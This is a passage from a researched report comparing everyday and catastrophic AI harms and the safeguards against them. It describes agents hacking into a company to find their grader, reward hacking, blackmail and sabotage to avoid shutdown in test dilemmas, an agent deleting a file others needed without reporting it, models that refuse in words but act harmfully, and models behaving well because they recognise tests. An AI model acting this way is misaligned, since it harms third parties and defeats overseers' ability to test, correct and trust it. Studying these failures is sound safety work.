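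Baum attributes the incident to training that focuses on reward. METR's finding fits that explanation well, since an agent seeking a high score has an obvious reason to find out what earns one. But an agent with an unclear task might look for the marking scheme for a more innocent reason, to find out what its developers want. Neither motive excuses breaking into another company's computers. The difference matters for predicting what the agents would do next, because an agent that was only trying to understand its task would have less reason to keep going once somebody explained it.

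Brinsa stresses that the models had no political agenda. This is reassuring about their aims but less so about the consequences, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company for something as trivial as information about a test.

### Is it mostly incompetence?

Many AI agent failures have nothing to do with scores. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them into categories that can overlap. Overeagerness was the largest specific category, at 43.4%, while 9.1% of complaints involved sycophancy and 6.0% involved reward hacking. Nearly four-fifths of the incidents did negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% did severe harm.

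Even some behaviour that researchers count as cheating may be carelessness. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's examples, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and filed no report. The agent may have ignored the other team to finish the task, or, like an inexperienced employee, it may not have understood that anybody needed the file.

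One way to tell cheating from incompetence is to change what the grader rewards. An incompetent model will make the same mistakes whatever the grader rewards, but o3 changed its behaviour drastically. Instructions can also help separate the two. Cheating became much rarer when Kouremetis explicitly banned it, so some models may not have realised that looking up a solution was against the rules. That misunderstanding doesn't explain the cheating that continued after models were given a detailed list of forbidden behaviour.

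Incompetence should become less of a problem as models improve, though the same isn't necessarily true of wrong aims. A more capable agent will delete fewer files by accident, but if it is trying to maximise a score, it will have more ways to do so.

### Do the experiments create what they find?

All the main experiments involve some artificial encouragement. Betley and colleagues trained their model only on bad code, MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied documents about cheating and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, and Højmark and colleagues implanted false beliefs. These experiments show that a tendency can arise, but not how often it arises in models people actually use. It doesn't always arise, as a search for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 found none.

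The objection is weaker against the o3 results than against the others. Højmark and colleagues used the false beliefs to measure reward-seeking and tested several versions of the same model in the same way, so the documents alone can't explain why later versions followed the grader more. The versions came from a real OpenAI training run, but one that left out safety training, so they weren't a finished product.

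Researchers have also found signs of reward-seeking that no experimenter deliberately induced. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader that neither the instructions nor its written reasoning had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So there is fairly good evidence that ordinary training produces some reward-seeking, but much less evidence that it produces the broad hostility that Betley and colleagues saw.

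### From cheating to taking control

Cheating on a test is still very different from planning to seize power. An agent that tampers with a chess game is trying to win that game, and controlling the world's power stations would not help. Reward-seeking could lead to a lasting loss of control only if a system pursued its score beyond the current task, treated human control as a threat to that score, and was able to overcome people trying to stop it.

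Some evidence supports the first of these steps, since o3's focus on graders appeared in many coding tasks. But Højmark and colleagues measured it only in coding, and they warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. The Hugging Face agents got as far as treating the boundaries of a test as an obstacle. Seeking to learn how a test is scored is still much less than seeking to control the people who score it, and nobody has observed a system that people could not switch off.

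A system that cared only about its score might be fairly easy to manage while people controlled the scoring. If they gave the highest marks for stopping, it would stop. Højmark and colleagues expect trouble when the grader is absent or makes mistakes, or when the system can take over the scoring. They also point out that a model may please its grader for another purpose, such as keeping developers from changing it. Such a model would have no reason to behave once developers could no longer change it, and the tests Højmark and colleagues used would not distinguish it from a model that values the score for its own sake.

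*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) expresses a common view in its title. The view is reasonable as a warning, but if the common-cause argument is right, cheating is mainly a by-product of the shared cause, like the thefts from pensioners in the blackout example. A developer could penalise a model for each kind of cheating on a public test until the rate fell to zero. If the model had learned only what graders notice, the chance of losing control of it would not change. To reduce that chance, the developer would have to change what training teaches the model to aim for, which would probably also reduce cheating.

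The case for treating sycophancy as the same failure as loss of control is weaker than the case for reward hacking. OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that training on ratings can increase flattery, but models may also flatter people because they learned from polite human writing, not because they are trying to please a grader. The only experiment described here that connects flattery with more serious misbehaviour found that misbehaviour in about one trial in 700, after training that included worse behaviour than flattery.

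### Do biased outputs belong to the same family?

Some biased systems also do well on the wrong measure. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program trained to predict how much each patient's treatment would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the program consistently underestimated how ill Black patients were. The health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated them as healthier. It predicted costs well, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed care. Correcting the underestimate would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

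This is broadly the same mistake as rewarding a coding agent for passing tests. The process that produces sycophancy can also produce bias, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer ones that match their prejudices. Other biases come from the training data. An image generator may draw nearly all surgeons as men because most of the surgeons in its training images were men, even if nobody ever rated its output.

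The part of the argument that leads to loss of control doesn't apply to the hospital program, because the program doesn't choose actions to raise its score. A more capable version would predict costs more accurately and be just as unfair, but it would have no reason to deceive the hospital or resist correction. Gray Swan's tracker makes a similar distinction. It lists reward hacking under loss of control, which it counts as a catastrophic risk, and lists bias among the general risks.

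## Which AI harms have no established route to catastrophe?

Unfair hospital software can hurt many patients, but nobody has shown how it would lead to a catastrophe. The same is true of several other common harms, including leaked personal data, sexual deepfakes and AI's electricity use.

A harm with no established route to catastrophe may still have one. For more than forty years, people used chlorofluorocarbons in fridges and spray cans without knowing of any danger to the planet. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 other scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. To establish that a harm has no route to catastrophe, one would have to find a step that can't happen, or show that preventing the harm leaves all the later steps unchanged.

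Records of past incidents can't establish a route from existing harms to catastrophe. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents. They argue that existing harms can accumulate into severe ones, for example to democracy or the environment. But the databases they used record single events, so harms that build up over years rarely appear, and only three of the incidents involved the resources that AI consumes.

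### Discriminatory decisions

Workday sells software that helps employers sort job applications, and more than 11,500 organisations use it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that its AI tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge let claims under California law go ahead, but that ruling doesn't settle whether the software discriminates.

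A prejudiced manager can turn away a few hundred people, but a biased hiring program could reject the same person at one employer after another. Workday points out, however, that each customer chooses and configures its own features. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues feared that biased systems could shut whole groups out of jobs, housing and healthcare.

From there, the route to catastrophe would run through persecution or revolt. Genocides have followed years of official discrimination, but governments and armed groups organised those killings, and nobody has shown that biased hiring software makes such a government more likely to take power. Another expert pointed to states that deliberately choose systems biased against a minority, such as the Uyghurs in China. The danger there comes from the state's intentions, which a perfectly accurate system might serve even better.

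Bias also doesn't consistently grow as models improve. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with paired résumés for 6,007 real American job postings and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between earlier and later generations. This doesn't help applicants much, since a developer may replace one kind of unfairness with another. Hacking ability, by contrast, has grown quickly from one generation to the next.

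### Lost privacy

Xinhua has counted 260 million people affected by data breaches in Japan since April 2026. That is about twice the country's population, so many people were presumably counted more than once, and nobody knows how much of the total is due to AI. AI developers also gather personal data. Problematic collection or use of data contributed to 86 of the incidents that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analysed, and many of the privacy cases involved companies copying material from the internet.

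Stolen data could help somebody attack a power grid. A criminal who knows a manager's name and holiday plans can imitate that manager more convincingly, which makes the first step of the blackout example more likely. Leaks at power companies, hospitals and government agencies therefore have a plausible route to catastrophe, but it is much harder to see one for the leaked address of somebody who bought shoes online. Researchers would have to find out whether the enormous supply of stolen data has made attacks on infrastructure more successful, or whether attackers already had all the information they needed.

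A data leak can cause severe harm without being a step towards catastrophe. A 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including missing people and people separated from their families by conflict.

### Surveillance

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, treats loss of privacy as a separate risk from malicious surveillance, which it groups with disinformation and propaganda. One difference is that a government that watches its citizens has a lasting use for what it learns, unlike a shop that loses its customer list.

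In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app from Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. It found that the system treated certain behaviour as suspicious, such as using too much electricity or often avoiding the front door.

Surveillance used to require many people. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and it still couldn't listen to everybody. AI can transcribe and summarise every phone call, and may pick out people who are likely to organise a protest before they have met. This could make surveillance a significant risk factor for permanent authoritarian rule, because it weakens protest, one of the main ways people get rid of a regime.

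East Germany also shows where this argument lacks support. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, yet the government collapsed within months in 1989, after the Soviet Union declined to intervene and the authorities held back from shooting at the crowds. Surveillance can identify opponents, but a permanent regime would also need reliable enforcers to arrest them, perhaps the automated police and soldiers discussed earlier. It would have to survive economic failures, foreign enemies and quarrels over who rules next, and there is no evidence yet that AI surveillance could keep a regime in power through all of that for generations.

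### Sexual deepfakes

People use AI to make pornographic images of classmates, colleagues and celebrities without their consent. Such images accounted for most of the incidents in which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues linked malicious use to psychological harm. The "undressing" tools they identified relied on open-source models such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify.

This supports the best argument for a link with catastrophe. A developer can't recall an open model or stop people from removing its safeguards, whether the model generates images or explains virology. Developers' willingness to publish their models may therefore contribute to both sexual deepfakes and biological misuse. However, an image generator doesn't help anyone grow a virus, and removing every image generator from the internet would leave the biology models available. To establish the link, researchers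 would have to show that tolerating harmful image models makes developers or governments more careless with more dangerous ones. Anger about deepfakes could instead lead to stricter rules for open models in general.

A criminal might also use a sexual deepfake to blackmail an official who has access to something dangerous. But real secrets probably give a blackmailer more power, because an official can truthfully say that a deepfake is fake, and more people will believe that denial as fakes become more common.

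### Copyright disputes

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle claims that it had used pirated books. It would take 67 settlements of that size to reach the $100 billion financial threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, and that money would be transferred from AI companies to authors and publishers rather than lost.

Of all the harms in this section, unpaid copying comes closest to having no route to catastrophe, because paying for the books changes who has the money but not the later steps. The best argument for a connection is that copying weakens people's position in the economy, as in gradual disempowerment. If a company can train a model on a novelist's books for nothing and then sell imitations, she loses income and bargaining power. But she loses bargaining power because the model can write novels, and she still has to compete with it after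 receiving $3,000.

A court's remedy for copyright infringement could affect catastrophic risk more than the infringement did. If judges banned companies from training on copyrighted work without permission, developers would have less data and might take longer to build models with dangerous abilities.

### Low-quality generated content

Several magazines closed their online submission forms because poor AI-generated work, commonly called "slop", was overwhelming their editors. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found no name for this harm in earlier research, so they called it "overburdening ecosystems". It also affects employers who receive large numbers of AI-written job applications.

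The most worrying example concerns open-source software. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues described projects struggling with false bug reports from AI. Banks and power companies rely on code that volunteers maintain, and a volunteer who spends a week checking invented flaws might miss a real one that attackers then exploit. This argument is plausible but needs evidence that serious flaws have stayed open for this reason. As noted earlier, software companies were finding and fixing a record number of flaws in autumn 2026, so AI may be helping maintainers more than it hinders them.

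Slop could also bury accurate information during a disaster. To cause many deaths this way, it would have to crowd out broadcasters and official warnings as well as search results and social media.

### Energy and water use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, less than 2% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency expects them to use about twice as much by 2030, mostly because of AI.

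Much of that electricity comes from burning fossil fuels, which contributes to climate change, and climate change could kill a very large number of people. But in 2025 the agency expected emissions from data centres to stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total until 2035. By Ord's test for a risk factor, the electricity AI uses probably matters much less than AI's effect on the rest of the sector's emissions, for example by helping engineers design better batteries or find more oil.

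Data centres also use water for cooling, which can worsen a shortage in a dry area. The shortage may be very serious for the people who live there, but it doesn't spread from town to town as a virus does.

Strain on the electricity grid is more closely connected to the threat models described earlier. If data centres use up a grid's spare capacity, engineers may need longer to restore power after an attack, which would make the last step of the blackout example more likely. But engineers could also disconnect the data centres in an emergency and send that power to homes and hospitals. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

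### What 272 experts predicted

The survey by Saeri and colleagues seems to contradict much of this, because its experts gave every AI risk a substantial chance of becoming catastrophic. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November.

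The experts considered the 24 kinds of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which draws on 74 earlier frameworks. These include discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental harm as well as weapons and misalignment. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their current practices but take no additional measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective measures to reduce the risks.

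Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

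Mitigation lowered the average severity of every risk, yet all 24 kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five remained above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with mitigation |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Centralisation of power | 11% |

These results cast doubt on any neat division between everyday and catastrophic harms. People who study these risks professionally judged that, with mitigation, environmental harm was as likely to become catastrophic as weapons and cyberattacks, and more likely than misalignment, at 9%. They may know of routes to catastrophe that outsiders have missed.

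### What counted as catastrophic

The experts estimated how much harm would occur, whether or not it could lead to mass death. MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, told them to use the highest severity level that applied if several types of harm were possible, so a $100 billion financial loss was enough by itself. The scale describes such a loss as "economic collapse", although it is less than a thousandth of annual world economic output.

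One expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Another took the threshold to be $20 billion a year and thought AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it.

The financial threshold could also explain much of the 12% for environmental harm. Suppose that AI causes 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, about 0.3% of the world's total, and that each tonne does $190 of damage, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023. Over five years, the damage comes to:

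110 million × 5 × $190 = $104.5 billion.

An expert who counted this as a financial loss could consider a catastrophe certain without expecting any particular disaster. Another might apply the scale's entry for environmental damage, which requires devastation across a continent, and give a probability close to zero. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, so if four of them gave 100% and the other 30 gave zero, the average would be 12%.

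That split is invented, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the threshold, or concentrated on financial harm because it was easy to quantify. They also described mitigation only briefly, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different groups produced the figures for different risks. The 120 experts on dangerous capabilities and the 34 environmental experts might have disagreed about which danger was greater. People who specialise in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. When all 272 experts could choose three risks from the whole list, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%.

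Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for an event that kills at least 800 million people. A forecaster could consistently give a 12% probability to a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% probability to the death of a tenth of humanity. Some of the gap might remain even if everyone answered the same question, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues note that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, where one comparable question uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

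It is also unclear how much of the risk AI adds. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they included every source of risk. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, experts may just associate AI with dangers that already existed. One expert in the survey called environmental risk "already severe without AI", but also thought that AI added significantly to it. The question was about harm from AI, but AI's share is difficult to separate from the warming that would happen anyway.

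## Do technical safeguards work against both everyday and catastrophic harms?

A technical safeguard can lower the risk of catastrophe even if the harm it was built to prevent has no causal path to catastrophe. For example, training a chatbot to be honest about tax forms might also make it more honest about its own failed safety tests. Lists of possible safeguards don't show how often this happens. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 frameworks and sorted them by type, but did not rate how well they work. Experiments that test whether a safeguard against one harm also reduces others are more useful, and most of them study model training.

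### Training models to behave well

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers or reward it for giving them. They can't write an example for every situation, so the result depends on how the model behaves in situations unlike its training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

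Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate audits, which looked for a wider range of misbehaviour, so a developer who checked only the dilemmas would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

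Training on a far smaller set of examples worked just as well on the dilemmas and better on an audit. In these examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. A manager might ask whether to meet a deadline by hiding a fault from an inspector. The training worked well only if Claude had first rewritten the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

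Learning to give good advice therefore changed how the model acted, which is good evidence of transfer. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. They worked mostly with older and smaller models, and say that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations.

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues were describing their most successful methods, and some of their other results support Lindsey's view. The 10,000 examples had little effect even on very similar dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4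 was also more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to counter ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, these results only show that a method that works on one test of a problem can work on another test of the same problem. They don't show whether training a chatbot to flatter people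 less would also make it less likely to deceive its overseers.

A model may learn different things from the same example depending on what it has read about itself. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the documents. This fits the earlier experiment with insecure code, in which the same code had different effects depending on why the user wanted it.

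### Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse as an agent?

Developers have mostly trained models to refuse in words, but an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by ordering a dangerous material or changing a power station's settings.

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models control of a two-armed robot and five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for the same things in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the control method. Results on a real robot were similar. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

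The models often misidentified the objects, which caused some of these failures. But telling them what the objects were did not make them refuse more often. In 21 of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and the bleach, and in 18 of those 21 it tried to pour them together anyway. With only five tasks and one wording of each, the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

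Software agents have the same weakness. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for handling data such as patient records, student data and company passwords, then asked them to misuse the tools. Sometimes a model wrote that it had to protect private data but retrieved the data anyway. When GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged it to use its tools, it took a forbidden action in 79% of the cases in which it refused in writing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%. A reminder to check whether each action was authorised made all six models safer, but in 219 cases a model still refused in writing and took the forbidden action anyway.

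Claude's better result came largely from not using its tools. Without special instructions, it used none in 74% of its runs. When the models did use tools, all six took a forbidden action most of the time. Training Claude to use its tools more, to make it a more useful agent, might therefore remove much of this apparent safety.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured transfer more directly by counting only requests that a model had refused in chat. When given tools, five open-weight models took unsafe actions on 10% to 52% of those requests. Differences in wording may have contributed, because the tool versions of the requests named the tools to use. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that violations rose substantially when models had tools, even with identical wording.

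All these experiments tested fairly ordinary harms, so they don't show whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen would also refuse to order the ingredients. But they are a good reason not to assume it would.

Developers can probably narrow the gap. Kutasov and colleagues found that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used conversations without tools. When they added descriptions of tools to those conversations, models behaved better in the dilemmas, even though the tools were irrelevant to the user's request.

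### Filters and the number of attempts

Filters, such as the biological classifiers described earlier, can check an agent's actions as well as users' requests and a model's answers. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden actions and removed personal data from the tools' outputs, leaks of personal data fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models tried forbidden actions about as often as before, so the improvement came from the filter rather than better behaviour.

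Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts at misuse. If criminals make 10,000 attempts at fraud, about 100 get through, and the filter has prevented nearly all the harm. But if a single success would be enough for a catastrophe, the number of attempts matters much more. For 100 independent attempts, the chance that the filter stops every one is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

At least one attempt therefore gets through about 63% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the filter would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

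This calculation can make filters look worse than they are, because getting past a filter is usually only one step towards a catastrophe. If each person who gets through has a 1% chance of completing the remaining steps, the chance of at least one catastrophe from 100 unfiltered attempts is about 63%. With the filter, only one person gets through, and the chance falls to about 1%. A filter that looked inadequate by itself therefore removes almost all the risk if the later steps are hard. It does much less if the model's answer makes those steps easy, or if the person who gets the answer posts it online.

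Real attempts are not independent either. They may all fail for the same reason, like attacks on a grid that engineers can run by hand, and the chance that any gets through would then be far below 63%. But attackers also learn from their failures and share tricks that work, so a filter that stops 99% of attempts this month may stop far fewer next month.

Developers often build separate filters for separate dangers. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which mentions interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A biological filter does almost nothing to prevent fraud, although the company can reuse the software that runs it for other filters.

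Anthropic also planned to limit the model's help with some AI research without telling users, but dropped the plan after heavy criticism. Breunig thinks this episode is a large part of why some AI researchers now suspect Claude of sabotaging their projects. When a safeguard is hidden, users can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake.

### Watching accounts for abuse

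Account monitoring looks for patterns in what a customer does over days or weeks. A customer who writes 5,000 nearly identical affectionate messages to widowers is probably committing fraud, even though any one of the messages would look innocent. Monitoring can also catch someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence and succeeded more than 90% of the time. A filter that checks each action separately could miss such a sequence.

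Monitoring takes time, so it works best against slow projects, and its success may depend more on an attack's speed than on its scale. Suppose a company needs two weeks to notice an abuser and close the account. A fraud ring that would have operated for a year loses 50 of its 52 weeks. A person who needs a model's help for six months to develop a pathogen also loses most of that help. But the hackers described earlier, who gained privileged access to some organisations within three hours, would have finished long before the company noticed them.

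Anthropic's published cases show that monitoring can catch both spies and romance scammers. They can't be used to estimate what share of abusers it misses, because a company can count only the ones it finds. A company could estimate that share by hiring people to imitate criminals, without telling its monitoring staff, and counting how many the staff miss.

Like customer checks, account monitoring does little against a misaligned model, so developers also have to monitor the model's own actions.

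### Testing by simulated attackers

Before releasing a model, developers can have people or other AI systems try to get past its safeguards, or put it in situations that encourage it to misbehave. This is usually called red teaming, although *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* notes that organisations use the term for very different activities. The same team can look for ways to make a model write scam letters and give advice on viruses, so the team's skills transfer easily.

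Tests find common failures much more reliably than rare ones. In 1,000 tests, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs will appear about ten times. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of appearing. Yet if people gave the model a million tasks a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day. This is a serious problem if one failure could be catastrophic. Testers can improve the odds by looking for weaknesses instead of choosing cases at random.

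Testing has already led to improvements. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail people in fictional scenarios, which prompted the new training methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists smaller problems. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and found ways around limits on what data it could reach. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact, but they show that a test can itself cause harm if the model has access to the real internet.

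A model may also behave well because it notices the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. A talk about the same work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in its blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

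### Do safety tests measure safety?

In 2024, many researchers worried that popular safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored 26 chat models on general ability, using a dozen tests of skills such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0% would mean they had no consistent relation.

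MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with ability. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the alignment tests barely differed from them. This is not very surprising, because both alignment tests give higher scores to answers that people like, and people like answers from capable models. But a company could train a larger model and present the rise in its alignment score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called *safetywashing*.

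Greater ability can reduce everyday harm while increasing catastrophic risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the ability that lets a model teach chemistry can also help people do harm. If a safety score rises only because models make fewer mistakes, catastrophic risk may be growing at the same time.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a weaker connection between ability and newer measures of misalignment. The correlation was −0.45 in an initial group of 21 models (on a scale from −1 to 1) but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. Models of similar ability also differed in safety depending on who had developed them, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety. These results don't refute the 2024 study, which used different tests, but they do suggest that some current tests measure something other than ability.

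Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a test can be a poor guide to safety even when its scores are unrelated to models' ability. A test can also become too easy. In the 2026 study, 11 of the 22 models refused every request on one older test of harmful requests, so the test could no longer distinguish between those 11.

### Reading a model's internal workings

When a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In principle, they could discover that a model has recognised a test or is hiding something, even if the model's output doesn't mention it.

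Gupta and colleagues used this approach to study why refusals fail in agents. They compared activations for harmful and harmless requests and found a pattern associated with refusal. In four of their five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Given one run with an unsafe action and one without, the pattern's strength also correctly identified the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

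Using the pattern to control the models worked less well, so for now it would be more useful for detecting unsafe actions than for preventing them. When Gupta and colleagues restored the pattern to the strength it has in chat, they prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model, but mostly because the models stopped using tools. Making the pattern strong enough to prevent nearly all unsafe actions also blocked useful ones or made the models' writing worse.

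Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned from trying to understand models completely to more practical safety problems. Lindsey explains that developers can now rely less on a model's written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate why its agents attacked real computer systems. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, researchers altered the model's activations to make it less aware that it was being tested.

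Methods that examine a model's activations could help detect both a chatbot that flatters its users and an agent that plans to escape, since in both cases the activations may indicate something different from what the model writes. These methods are less useful against human misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist may have no hidden aims, and the terrorist's intentions are not in the model's activations.

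### The safeguards compared

In the table, "supported" means experiments or real cases show the safeguard working against at least some harms of that kind. "Doubtful" means the evidence is mixed or there is an important way around the safeguard, and "untested" means direct evidence is lacking. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the last column is based on evidence about steps that could lead to one. The ratings apply only to models that a developer still controls, not to open-weight models that people run themselves.

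| Safeguard | Everyday harms | Catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave well | Supported: reduces deception and sycophancy in tests | Doubtful: carries over to some fictional dilemmas, but unevenly |
| Refusals in chat | Supported: models refuse many harmful requests | Doubtful: some chatbots have still given detailed instructions about pathogens |
| Refusals by agents | Doubtful: agents often do what they refuse to do in chat | Untested: the experiments used ordinary harms |
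| Filters | Supported: reduce leaks of personal data | Doubtful: one success may be enough |
| Account monitoring | Supported: has exposed large-scale romance fraud | Doubtful: has caught spies, but is too slow for some attacks |
| Simulated attackers | Supported: find common failures that developers can fix | Doubtful: can miss rare failures, and models may recognise tests |
| Interpretability | Doubtful: predicts unsafe actions better than it prevents them | Untested: has helped with audits, but never against a real attempt to take control |

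## Do laws, company policies and incident reports cover both kinds of harm?

A developer can have all these safeguards available and still decide not to use them. Its obligations depend on the law and its published policies, which mostly deal with everyday harms and catastrophic ones separately.

### Which dangers do the companies track?

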